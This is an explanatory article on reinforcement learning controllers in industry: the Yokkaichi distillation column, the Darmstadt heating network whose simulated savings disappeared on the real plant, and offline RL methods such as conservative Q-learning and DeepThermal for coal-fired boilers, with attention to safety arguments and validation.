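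Because preferences accumulate over rounds, random errors tend to cancel. Azar and colleagues proved that the eventual loss of performance depends on the average of the errors, whereas the standard bounds for older methods depend on the largest error. Both bounds multiply the error by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 760 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer this method, but its bound is far too loose to support a safety argument.

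### From a table to a plant

A table of preferences works only for small problems. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis at Nara, replaced the table with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The agent estimates the preference for a new state and action, written together as *x*, from its similarity to stored examples:

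$$\hat\Psi(x) = \sum_{n} \alpha_n\, k(\tilde x_n, x)$$

The agent fits each weight α to all the data gathered so far, so old samples stay useful. It stores a new example only if the examples it already has cannot represent it well. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, a regular grid of the usual density would have needed 1,240,029 functions, whereas the kernel method needed fewer than 200.

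The small policy steps also help the kernel because each new batch of samples falls close to the last one, where the stored examples already give decent estimates. Cui compared the method with two kernel algorithms that lack the penalty. All three succeeded in at least 84% of trials with two joints. With 40 joints, Cui's method succeeded in 77% of trials, and the others in 22% and 2%.

The "factorial" part reduces the number of actions to compare. Four valves with five possible moves each give 625 combinations, and every extra valve multiplies that by five. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium*, the Yokogawa and Nara patent (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), gives each valve its own agent. The agents can share the same plant measurements, and an agent may also see the settings of valves it does not control, but each learns separately. Four agents then compare five moves each,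 or 20 in total. At Yokkaichi, with only two valves, the reduction is modest. The drawback is that each agent's surroundings keep changing because the other agent is learning too. Small policy steps presumably make this less disruptive.

### What "30 trials" leaves out

Yokogawa's best-known figure for the algorithm comes from a simulated vinyl acetate plant with four valves and nine sensors. Kanokogi, who co-invented the algorithm and works at Yokogawa, reports in *Case Study* (2022) that it reached optimised operation in about 30 trial-and-error cycles, whereas reinforcement learning can take millions.

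A trial in this sense is probably much longer than a single valve move. In Cui's smaller robot-arm experiments, one round of learning used five runs of 100 steps. Thirty such rounds would be 15,000 steps, which would take more than five months on the real column at one valve adjustment every 15 minutes. An algorithm that needs very few trials by the standards of the field can therefore still need a simulator.

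The low number of trials is also partly due to human expertise. When asked how 30 trials could be enough, Kanokogi credited the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa had built into the algorithm (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A*, 2022). Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the method, has likewise called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. The trial count also leaves out some of the engineers' work. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues, including Kanokogi and Matsubara, acknowledge that much of the time needed to get such an algorithm working is spent trying out its settings.

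Yokogawa once let the algorithm learn on real equipment. In early 2020, at the company's own semiconductor plant in Komagane, the agent experimented with the heating and ventilation for a day during a scheduled production outage. After about 20 iterations it ran the system well enough to support production, and it kept adjusting its model for months. Kanokogi says the company chose that site because the job was modest and the safety risk small. The risk is greater in the distillation column, which is full of flammable butadiene.

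### From advice to control

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020, and the agent first took direct control 17 months later. The team spent most of that time checking the agent.

Development began with a simulator. Yokogawa's announcement of March 2022 describes a plant model generated from design information, while Control Global's 2026 account mentions actual plant data. Both may be right, since engineers often build a model from drawings and then adjust it to match plant records. The difference matters because drawings don't show how a column has aged. The agent trained only in the simulator, and good results in simulation can disappear on real equipment, as they did on a factory heating network in Darmstadt.

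Engineers then tested the trained policy on past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data. They checked whether control was stable, whether the product met specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If they could not easily explain the policy's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they sent it back for more training.

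For the next six months the agent only recommended valve settings. Operators read each one and, if they accepted it, typed it into the DCS themselves. If a recommendation came every 15 minutes around the clock, they would have judged about 17,500 of them. This was the policy's first use on the real column, with real weather and delays, and operators could reject a bad setting before it reached the valve.

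Six months of advising operators cannot fully test how a controller recovers from its own errors, because that requires letting it act alone. When an operator rejects a bad setting, nobody learns whether the controller would have recovered from it. Operators also make corrections that keep the column in conditions they are comfortable with, so the controller rarely has to deal with the consequences of its errors.

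The learned controller ran the column from 17 January 2022 through the plant's existing distributed control system (DCS). Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the controller could command. The alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The DCS also works alongside the plant's emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The companies had planned in advance what to do if the controller malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off at any time.

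For well-understood processes, Bloor and colleagues favour having the agent pick set points while a proven controller moves the valves. The agent at Yokkaichi has more direct authority. It sets the valves itself, because no conventional controller had managed to do so. If someone switches the agent off, the operators have to go back to adjusting two valves by hand. They did this every shift until 2022, but a recruit who joined later may hardly have done it. Regular practice would keep operators able to take over, much as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

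### What the companies report

The agent ran the column continuously for 35 days, until 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and the column made no off-specification product.

One member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa about several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The calls came even though engineers had screened the policy for behaviour they could not explain and the agent had already spent six months giving advice. The headline result of "no takeover" therefore partly reflects the operators' willingness to leave the agent alone during a closely watched trial, as well as the agent's performance. Their patience seems to have been justified in this case, but a plant that rewards runs without takeovers could teach its operators to wait too long before intervening.

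After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the agent resumed work and stayed in service for the rest of the year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept working through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. The version in use holds the level within 5% either side of its target, and staff want to narrow that to about 2%.

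The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions. A footnote in the 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving applies to one task on one column, not to the plant's total steam use. The comparison is also with manual control. Any automatic controller that could adjust both valves at once, which staff say a person cannot do, might have achieved some of the same saving. How much a plant gains probably depends as much on the control method being replaced as on the agent. At Komagane, where engineers had spent years making the existing system more efficient, the same algorithm cut gas consumption by 3.6%.

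In 2026 Sakura told Yokogawa's user conference that the system had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. That was still the case in September 2026.

Almost all of this information comes from the vendor and its customer. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and the rest of the trade press mostly carried interviews with its staff or the companies' announcement. There has been some outside scrutiny. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that Japan's economy ministry subsidised the trial under an industrial safety programme. According to OGN News, the algorithm won the Prime Minister's Prize at the Japan Industrial Technology Awards. It also won a 2025 Vaaler Award, which a panel of experienced engineers judges on significance, novelty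 and breadth of application, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*. Those criteria don't require anyone to check the column's steam use. No independent measurement of its performance seems to be public.

The most persuasive evidence may be that ENEOS Materials still uses the agent. A company can easily put its name to a flattering press release, but it would lose money every day if a controller spoiled its butadiene, so continued use is good evidence that the agent does its ordinary job well. It is much weaker evidence about rare and dangerous failures, because a plant could run for years without one.

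### What four clean years prove

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through *n* hours without a dangerous failure is then

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

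At any higher rate, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure-free running | Hours | 95% upper bound, per hour | Equivalent to one dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35-day test | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| Four years | 35,040 | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| Needed to reach the SIL 1 limit | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |

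Four years without a dangerous failure are thus compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 months. This upper bound is nearly nine times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is not enough to establish that.

The real bound is looser than this, because the four years include shutdowns, when the agent had nothing to control, so it has run for fewer hours than the calculation assumes. The calculation also assumes that the same controller ran throughout. Yokogawa's case study mentions a new and more stable version that started in April 2022, although the 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant. Staff have also been building a successor that should hold the level more tightly. Strictly, the hours should be counted from zero for each new version, so each time ENEOS Materials improves its controller,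 its past record becomes weaker evidence about the one in use.

The assumption of a constant rate also does not account for conditions the column may never have encountered. The column has run through hot summers, cold winters and daily changes in feedstock, so its record is informative about those. But the record may not include a level gauge sticking while the tower filled, as happened at Texas City. Thousands of uneventful hours with a working gauge would not show whether the policy would respond badly to that fault.

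The column's record also can't be credited to the policy alone, because the agent worked inside fixed limits and operators were watching. The column would have run just as smoothly if the limits had blocked an unsafe command once a week. A count of how often the limits overrode the agent would be better evidence about the policy, and engineers could learn from it within months because overrides should be more common than accidents. In their public accounts, the companies concentrate on the outcome.

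The argument for the plant's safety therefore has to rest mainly on equipment that does not depend on the agent. If the pessimistic figure is right, the agent creates a dangerous situation about 0.75 times a year. With a separate safety function that fails on one demand in 100, the SIL 2 limit, an accident would follow about once in 130 years. To meet the common target of one fatal accident in 10,000 years, that function could fail no more than about once in 7,500 demands, which falls within SIL 3. Other barriers, such as an operator who notices in time, would ease the requirement. Engineers can support a figure like that by analysing a simple trip circuit and testing its parts, and they need to know only how often the agent might create a demand on the trip.

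That calculation fails if a single fault can affect both the agent and the trip. If a level gauge reads low, the agent could overfill the column, and a trip that relied on the same gauge could fail to act. The safety function must therefore be physically separate and inaccessible to the agent. With that separation, ENEOS Materials can keep retraining its controller without having to prove each time that the new one is safe enough to run without the trip.

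## A factory heating network where the simulated gains disappeared

Unlike the distillation column at Yokkaichi, the heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant of the Technical University of Darmstadt, already had an automatic controller, a set of fixed rules in its PLC. In simulation, a reinforcement learning agent ran the network at 18% lower cost than the rules did. On the real network, the agent's operating costs were slightly higher than those of the rules, and it supplied cooler water. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report both results in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* and discuss possible causes.

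### What the agent controls

The network heats the factory's production processes and its building. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a condensing boiler burns gas for heat alone. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid, so a CHP unit earns most when electricity is expensive. The factory may need the heat at other hours, so an insulated storage tank can take it in while prices are high and release it later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the consumers, and no controller can command it directly.

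The target temperature is 70 °C in production mode and 55 °C in building mode. The middle of the buffer must also stay between 45 and 85 °C in production mode and between 40 and 85 °C in building mode.

Every three minutes the agent receives three temperatures from each tank, the current demand for heat and electricity, the energy prices and the state of the equipment. It chooses "off" or one of two temperature set points for each CHP unit and for the boiler, and charge, discharge or idle for the storage tank, which gives 81 possible combinations. These commands override the rules, but the PLC's local loops still sequence the pumps and valves and regulate temperatures. The agent's role is close to the modest one that Bloor and colleagues recommend.

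An action mask protects the CHP units, which wear out faster if they start and stop often. A mask *m* is 1 for each permitted action and 0 for each forbidden one, and it changes the policy's probabilities to

$$\pi_m(a|s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}$$

Once a CHP unit starts, the mask removes "off" from the agent's options for three hours, or 60 consecutive decisions. This is stricter than the manufacturer's requirement, which is only that runs average at least three hours.

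Masks can also make learning easier. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) trained agents to run a simulated recycling plant, where an agent could waste a step by sending material to a busy press. Without a mask, every learned policy scored far below a simple rule. Adding one improved them all substantially, but the simple rule still scored best.

The last safeguard at Darmstadt is a fallback to the old rules. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves its permitted range, the PLC restores those rules until the temperature recovers, and then the agent resumes. Unlike at Yokkaichi, switching off the agent leaves an automatic controller that can run the whole network.

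### The results side by side

The team trained the agent on simulated weeks, then compared it with the rules over 90 simulated days and three real days. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
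| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the CHP units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The clearest failure is the temperature shortfall, which was more than three times as large under the agent as under the rules. Lademann and colleagues attribute the agent's much lower total reward to this shortfall. On the real network, the agent still outperformed the rules only on emissions, and its lead shrank from 9% in simulation to about 1%.

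The agent was about as efficient on the plant as in the simulator, but it lost its lead because the rules were five percentage points more efficient on the plant. Cost also shifted in the rules' favor, rising by 1.4 cents for the agent and falling by 0.5 cents for the rules. Either the simulator underestimated the rules' performance or conditions on the three days of plant operation happened to suit them. A simulated saving depends on the simulated results of both controllers, but engineers tend to check the new controller's results more carefully than the old one's.

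Three days is too short to settle the smaller differences. An average run length of 10.8 hours, for example, is based on at most six or seven runs in 72 hours. A cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily change sign in another week.

The team kept the operating mode, the heat demand and the electricity use of the other processes the same for both controllers, but it could not control how much heat the tanks held when each trial began. A controller that starts with a full tank has heat it did not have to produce, so the total reward is the least reliable figure in the table. Lademann and colleagues therefore prefer the other five measures, which they normalised so that they could be compared across different starting states and trial lengths.

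A cold start probably cannot explain the whole shortfall. If the 3.5 K is an average over time, cold tanks alone would have had to keep the water an extra 10 K below target for about 17 hours to produce the difference from the rule-based controller.

The team has published its data, so outsiders can examine this trial more closely than the one at Yokkaichi. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains 16 months of operating conditions at one-minute resolution, along with results for model predictive control and for a controller in which the components bid for heat in an auction.

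### A policy no engineer would have written

In both the simulator and the real plant, the agent kept the storage tank constantly active and frequently switched it between charging and discharging. It never started the second CHP unit, even while the water in the real network was several degrees too cool.

The switching makes temperatures easier to hold steady. With the storage tank constantly in use, the heat sources have more water to warm or cool, so temperatures change more slowly. But the tank is meant to shift heat production from expensive hours to cheap ones, and the agent did not use it for that, so its 18% saving in simulation did not come from price swings.

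Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept behaviour so unlike the familiar rules, but they do not report that any operator objected. The phone calls at Yokkaichi make the warning plausible. Operators would have good reason to be suspicious, and at Darmstadt they would have been right. A tank that keeps switching between charging and discharging could be steadying the network, or it could have a faulty sensor or a badly tuned loop, and the operator's screen may look much the same in each case.

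The paper gives three connected reasons why the agent did not respond to the price swings. One is that it received neither demand forecasts nor upcoming prices, although the factory's electricity tariff follows the day-ahead market, which sets prices a day in advance. The agent therefore had to guess from the current price and its training whether to save heat for later.

The reward was another likely cause. It had roughly this form:

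$$r = -\left(C_{\text{electricity}} + C_{\text{gas}} + C_{\text{maintenance}}\right) - \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The penalties *p* covered temperature deviations, start-ups, runs that were too short, and training episodes that ended early. None of these has a market price, so the team chose the weights *w* using the rule-based controller as a reference. If the weight on temperature deviations is high, a policy can score well by holding temperatures level and ignoring prices, which is close to what the agent learned. The weight on start-ups may have been too low, because the average CHP run in simulation was 4.4 hours, not far above the three-hour minimum that the mask enforced.

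Discounting made delayed savings count for less. At one decision every three minutes, a day contains 480 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice in research, a saving one day ahead has a weight of

$$0.99^{480} \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1% of an immediate saving. With γ at 0.999 the weight is 62%, but a saving a week ahead still counts for only about 3%. The team let an automatic search choose γ and judged the candidates by their undiscounted totals, which was sensible, yet Lademann and colleagues still conclude that the agent gave future rewards too little weight. A longer control step would have helped. With 15-minute steps, even a γ of 0.99 gives the next day a weight of 38%. The team chose three minutes partly to keep the simulation fast, and did not test whether that was short enough to capture everything that matters in the network.

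These three causes explain a missed opportunity, but they cannot by themselves explain why the agent did worse on the plant than in the simulator. In the simulator it also had no forecasts and used the same reward and discounting, yet it beat the rules. Something that differed between the simulator and the plant must have caused the drop.

### Where the simulator and the plant differ

Engineers can measure the simulation-to-reality gap by comparing a policy's results in the simulator with its results on the plant. At Darmstadt, the cost rose from 7.2 cents in the simulator to 8.6 cents on the plant. Engineers can also compare the policy with the best controller available on the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of RL in mobile networks, recommends this second method in practice because nobody knows how well the ideal policy would do on real equipment. By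 that measure, the Darmstadt agent did worse than the rule-based controller by 0.3 cents and 2.4 K.

The Darmstadt simulator modelled the physical components and the logic of the local controllers, and the team adjusted its parameters to match measurements. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues tested an early version over 24 hours and found that it underestimated electrical energy by 13.3% and gas by 11.6%. The version used for the trial was off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas over two days.

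Errors of that size can offset much of an 18% saving because operating cost is the cost of gas minus the revenue from electricity. Suppose each kilowatt-hour takes 12 cents of gas and earns back 4 cents of electricity, for a net cost of 8 cents. If the plant burns 5% more gas than the simulator predicts and generates 6% less electricity, the net cost rises to 8.84 cents, an increase of more than 10%, which would cancel over half of the simulated saving.

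Accumulated energy is also a weak test of a simulator that has to predict temperatures. A model that is 20% too high all morning and 20% too low all afternoon can match the day's total exactly. An agent trained on it would learn to expect heat at the wrong times, and the Darmstadt agent did worst on temperature.

In the early tests, the conventional rules controlled both the plant and the simulator. If the team calibrated the later version the same way, its figures show that the simulator was fairly accurate when the rules ran the network. But the agent used the storage tank in a way the rules never had, so it depended on parts of the model that those tests barely covered.

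During calibration, several parameters ended up at the edge of the ranges the team had allowed, which was a warning sign. This typically happens when the fitting program adjusts a parameter to compensate for a problem that closer fitting cannot fix, such as a process missing from the model or a faulty measurement.

The storage tanks are a likely place for such an error. Hot water floats on cold, so a partly charged tank has a warm layer above a cool one. Three sensors show only roughly where the boundary lies. If they sat at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the tank's height, the boundary could move through nearly a quarter of the tank without changing any reading. Lademann and colleagues say that nobody can accurately determine how much heat the storage holds. The agent also had only three sensors per tank in simulation, but it learned to interpret their readings there, and real water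 may mix differently. Storage causes similar problems in power grids, where *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) lists neglected battery losses and biased charge sensors among the reasons why controllers trained in ideal simulators fail on real networks.

Choosing the policy with the best simulated score adds a further bias, since a policy can score well by being good or by benefiting from the simulator's mistakes. *The Open Ant* (2026) tested this directly on a small walking robot, and the policy with the best simulated score ranked sixth of about ten on the physical machine. The Darmstadt team also tuned its agent in simulation, so the version it took to the plant may have scored well partly because of the simulator's mistakes.

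Lademann and colleagues do not estimate how much each of these differences contributed. Finding out would require more trials, which each take several days of plant time. A better simulator would also soon become inaccurate, because equipment loses efficiency and owners add components. Each major change may require recalibration, retraining and another search for good settings. The team next plans to rely less on the simulator by learning from recorded operating data.

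### Other machines, with mixed results

Some agents do transfer well from simulation to real equipment. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes an agent that learned to control a loader's speed in a simulator and then drove the real machine without further training. When the requested speed rose and fell in a smooth wave, the agent lagged by 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a conventional PID controller. The typical speed error was 0.91 metres per second for the agent and 2.35 for PID.

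The advantage was much smaller in an ordinary work cycle than in the first test. Two better-tuned PID controllers came close to the agent's accuracy, although they varied the engine speed much more. A third gave smoother commands than the agent but tracked the speed poorly. The agent offered the best compromise, and the loader's developers plan to use it.

Transfer also depends on what the simulator includes. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), agents learned difficult manoeuvres for skid-steer loaders, but those trained without simulated sensor noise did not work reliably on the real machines. The fixes included adding noise, pushing the simulated loader, and slightly changing the simulator in every training episode, a technique called domain randomisation. The team also replaced part of its physical model with one trained on data from the real wheels. Similar methods might have helped at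 Darmstadt, but not with anything the model left out.

If the equipment can withstand it, training on the real equipment avoids the simulator's errors. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares an agent trained on real hydraulic hardware with one trained only in simulation. Both adjusted the gains of a conventional controller, and a third version kept them fixed. The figures are tracking errors, so lower is better.

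| Controller | Slowest signal (0.5 Hz) | Three other test signals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the hardware | 5.51 | 5.95, 8.71, 11.35 |
| Agent trained in simulation | 5.32 | 6.76, 10.18, 12.97 |
| Fixed gains | 3.27 | 6.31, 9.73, 12.97 |

On the three other signals, the hardware-trained agent's error was 12 to 14% lower than the simulation-trained agent's. The simulation-trained agent never clearly beat the fixed gains, the same result as at Darmstadt but on a much smaller machine. On the slowest signal, the fixed gains performed much better than both agents.

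A field trial in homes also shows why cost and service should be assessed together. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that RL reduced the engineering work, but that model predictive control performed better once energy savings were adjusted for comfort. The adjustment matters because a heating controller can always save money by letting people get cold. At Darmstadt, the agent supplied cooler water but did not save money.

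Loaders and actuators are easier to test than heating networks because they respond within seconds, so engineers can repeat a test many times in an afternoon. A heating network has daily price cycles and weekly demand patterns, so a single fair comparison takes at least a week. Engineers therefore have to rely on its simulator for much longer between checks.

### The nine challenges as a checklist

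Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, drew up a list of nine obstacles that keep RL out of practical use. Applied to Darmstadt, it looks like this:

| Challenge | At Darmstadt |
|---|---|
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Avoided by training in a simulator |
| Delays in sensors, equipment or rewards | Present: storing heat pays off hours later |
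| Many states and actions | Mild: the team reduced the choices to 81 |
| Safety constraints | Present: temperature limits, minimum runtimes |
| Partial observability and change over time | Present: few tank sensors, no forecasts, ageing equipment |
| Several objectives in one reward | Present: cost, temperature and wear compete |
| Fast enough decisions | Not a difficulty at one decision every three minutes |
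| Learning from recorded data | Not attempted |
| Explaining the policy to operators | Present: the storage switching and the idle unit |

Five of the nine items on the list are clearly present here. The simulator's errors, which probably did the most damage, are not a separate item. The list was written on the assumption that good simulators rarely exist for real systems and that agents would mostly have to learn from the systems themselves. It includes transfer from simulation under partial observability, because the agent cannot observe how the simulator and the real system differ. That is a fair classification, but a team could work through all nine items without asking how it had validated its simulator.

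The challenges also compound. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, added delays, noise, faulty sensors and changes in the robots' bodies to simulations that two leading algorithms could control almost perfectly. At the mildest settings, each disturbance alone left performance close to the best possible. With all of them together, one algorithm's score fell from 999 to 788 on a four-legged robot and from 934 to 103 on a humanoid, which falls over much more easily. The four-legged robot is the better comparison for a heating network, which is slow and stable, but its score still fell by about a fifth. At Darmstadt, several shortcomings that each looked tolerable may likewise have combined to produce a poor controller.

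Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against controllers that "lazily rely on the watchdog" (the fallback). If triggering the fallback carries no penalty in training, an agent can learn to leave difficult situations to it. The Darmstadt reward guarded against this by penalising episodes that ended early. But on the real network, the evaluation continued through any fallback intervention, so the published scores reflect the agent and the fallback together. The comparison does not include how often the fallback rules had to take over.

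The fallback was also set to prevent extreme temperatures rather than poor service. In production mode, the supply water could fall several degrees short of its 70 °C target while the middle of the buffer stayed far above 45 °C, the temperature at which the PLC would intervene. A second, tighter threshold could have returned control to the rules if, for example, the supply stayed more than 2 K below target for an hour. The agent would then have run the network for less of the trial, but the consumers would have had warmer water.

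## Power plants and data centres where agents learn only from recorded data

Offline RL, which the Darmstadt team plans to try next, suits industry because a plant's data historian already holds years of readings and valve settings to learn from. Two Chinese projects have used it at working sites. DeepThermal advises the operators of coal-fired power stations, and a later system controls the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre. Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University is the lead author on both.

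### Why an untried setting can look best

Suppose a boiler has two air-flow settings, normal and high. Operators have always used normal, which earns 1 point per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its long-run value is 10. The true value of high is 4, because the extra air carries heat up the chimney, but the records contain no examples of that setting. A neural network will still estimate a value for high, say 12, by extrapolating from situations it has seen.

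The agent now prefers the high setting, and the error spreads to the normal setting, which the records cover well. The value of an action includes the value of the best next action, so the estimate for normal becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. If the network's estimate for high stays 2 points above its estimate for normal, both climb until they settle at 28 for normal and 30 for high.

An estimate that was too low would have done no harm here, since the agent would have ignored the setting. But a real boiler has dozens of valves and a vast number of untried combinations, and an agent that searches them for the highest estimate tends to find the ones the network has overrated most. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error. An agent that learned by trial and error would try an overrated setting, score badly and correct its estimate, but an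 offline agent can't do this until it runs the plant.

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe the effect can be. Controllers learned to start up a simulated polymerisation reactor from records of 100 earlier start-ups. The coolant temperature could be set anywhere between 280 and 400 K, but in the records it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of that range. When the controller simply took the action with the highest predicted return, 13 of 15 start-ups failed.

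### Penalties for leaving the records

The usual remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about anything the data do not cover. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that the value estimate Q minimises during training:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

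D is the set of records, μ the actions the agent currently favours, and π̂β the actions the operators took. The target *y* is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The last term keeps the estimate for each recorded action close to its recorded outcome. No recorded outcome constrains the estimate for high air flow, so the first term can push it below 10, and the agent goes back to the normal setting.

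Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy does not exceed its true value. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the recorded behaviour had some chance of taking every action, which is not true of a setting nobody has used. The penalty also tends to make estimates too low, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If high air flow were really worth 11, the agent would miss the improvement, and nothing in the records would reveal the mistake.

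Chan and colleagues instead subtracted three times the model's uncertainty from each predicted return. With this penalty, none of the 15 start-ups failed. The controller stayed close to the recorded actions, and its median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the records.

They deliberately avoid calling this a guarantee. If the uncertainty estimates are right, there is a 99.87% probability that the true value of any one action picked in advance exceeds its penalised estimate. But the controller compares several hundred actions at every step and takes the one that looks best, so that probability does not apply to its choice. Even if the 15 runs are treated as independent, observing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

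### A simulator learned from a boiler's records

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it with air into a furnace at 20 to 48 locations, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators set 70 to 100 main control variables. Modern units already burn coal at 90 to 94% efficiency, but *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that raising efficiency by half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

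The team first trained a simulator on one to two years of records from each plant, or one to two million samples taken 20 to 30 seconds apart. The simulator is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory helps because sensors cannot capture everything in the hottest parts of the furnace. The network's structure follows the order of the process, so the part for coal grinding feeds the part for burning, which feeds the part for steam. During training, the team gradually replaced real readings with the network's own predictions so that it learned to cope with errors that build up over several steps.

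DeepThermal therefore still depends on a simulator, although nobody had to build it by hand. Zhan and colleagues report that the simulator predicted the plant's behaviour much better than four standard methods. The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of their root-mean-square errors are smaller than the matching mean absolute errors, which is impossible on the same data. One of the two measures is probably mislabelled, though both rank the methods in the same order.

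The agent's reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. Separate costs covered violations of limits on load, furnace pressure and temperature. The team framed the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which limits such costs only on average. Because the costs were combined into one weighted sum, a policy could also offset poor pressure control with good temperature control.

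The agent learned two estimates of future reward and used the lower one to avoid overestimating it. It used a single estimate for the costs, because taking the lower of two would lead it to underestimate them and take too many risks.

The team called its way of using the simulator "restrictive exploration". Starting from a real recorded state, the agent tried actions in the simulator for a few steps, and each simulated step had to pass through two filters. The first added small random disturbances to the simulator's inputs and measured how much the prediction changed. If it changed a lot, the training program threw the step away. The second used another network to estimate how common such a combination of state and action was in the records. Familiar steps kept their full reward. If the familiarity *p* fell below a threshold *l*, the reward shrank:

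$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + w\,(l - p)}$$

With a weight *w* of 5, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The agent could learn to take actions the operators had never taken, as long as the simulator's predictions for those actions were stable and the actions were still beneficial after the discount.

A stable prediction can still be wrong, for instance if the simulator's training data includes no periods when slag covered the furnace walls. The discount also applies only to rewards. If the simulator underestimates furnace pressure in an unfamiliar state, the agent's cost estimate includes the full error, and only the reduced reward discourages the agent from entering that state.

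### Hour-long tests with an operator in between

Zhan and colleagues published results from two of the four power stations that installed DeepThermal.

| Power station and load | Length of test | Largest rise in combustion efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning, 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
| Nanning, 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning, 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
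| Langfang, 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang, 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang, 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

Each figure is the largest rise in efficiency above its value at the start of the test. Fluctuation alone would also raise efficiency above its starting value at some point in an hour, so these figures probably overstate the average gain. The tests compared efficiency before and after, but did not include a matching period in which operators worked unaided.

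Other measurements suggest that part of the gain was real. In the 200 MW test at Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C. By a common rule of thumb, cooling the exhaust by 20 °C raises efficiency by about one percentage point, so this drop would explain about 0.4 of the 0.65 points gained. In the 300 MW test, the unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. Tests of an hour or two are too short to show whether such gains last when the coal or the weather changes.

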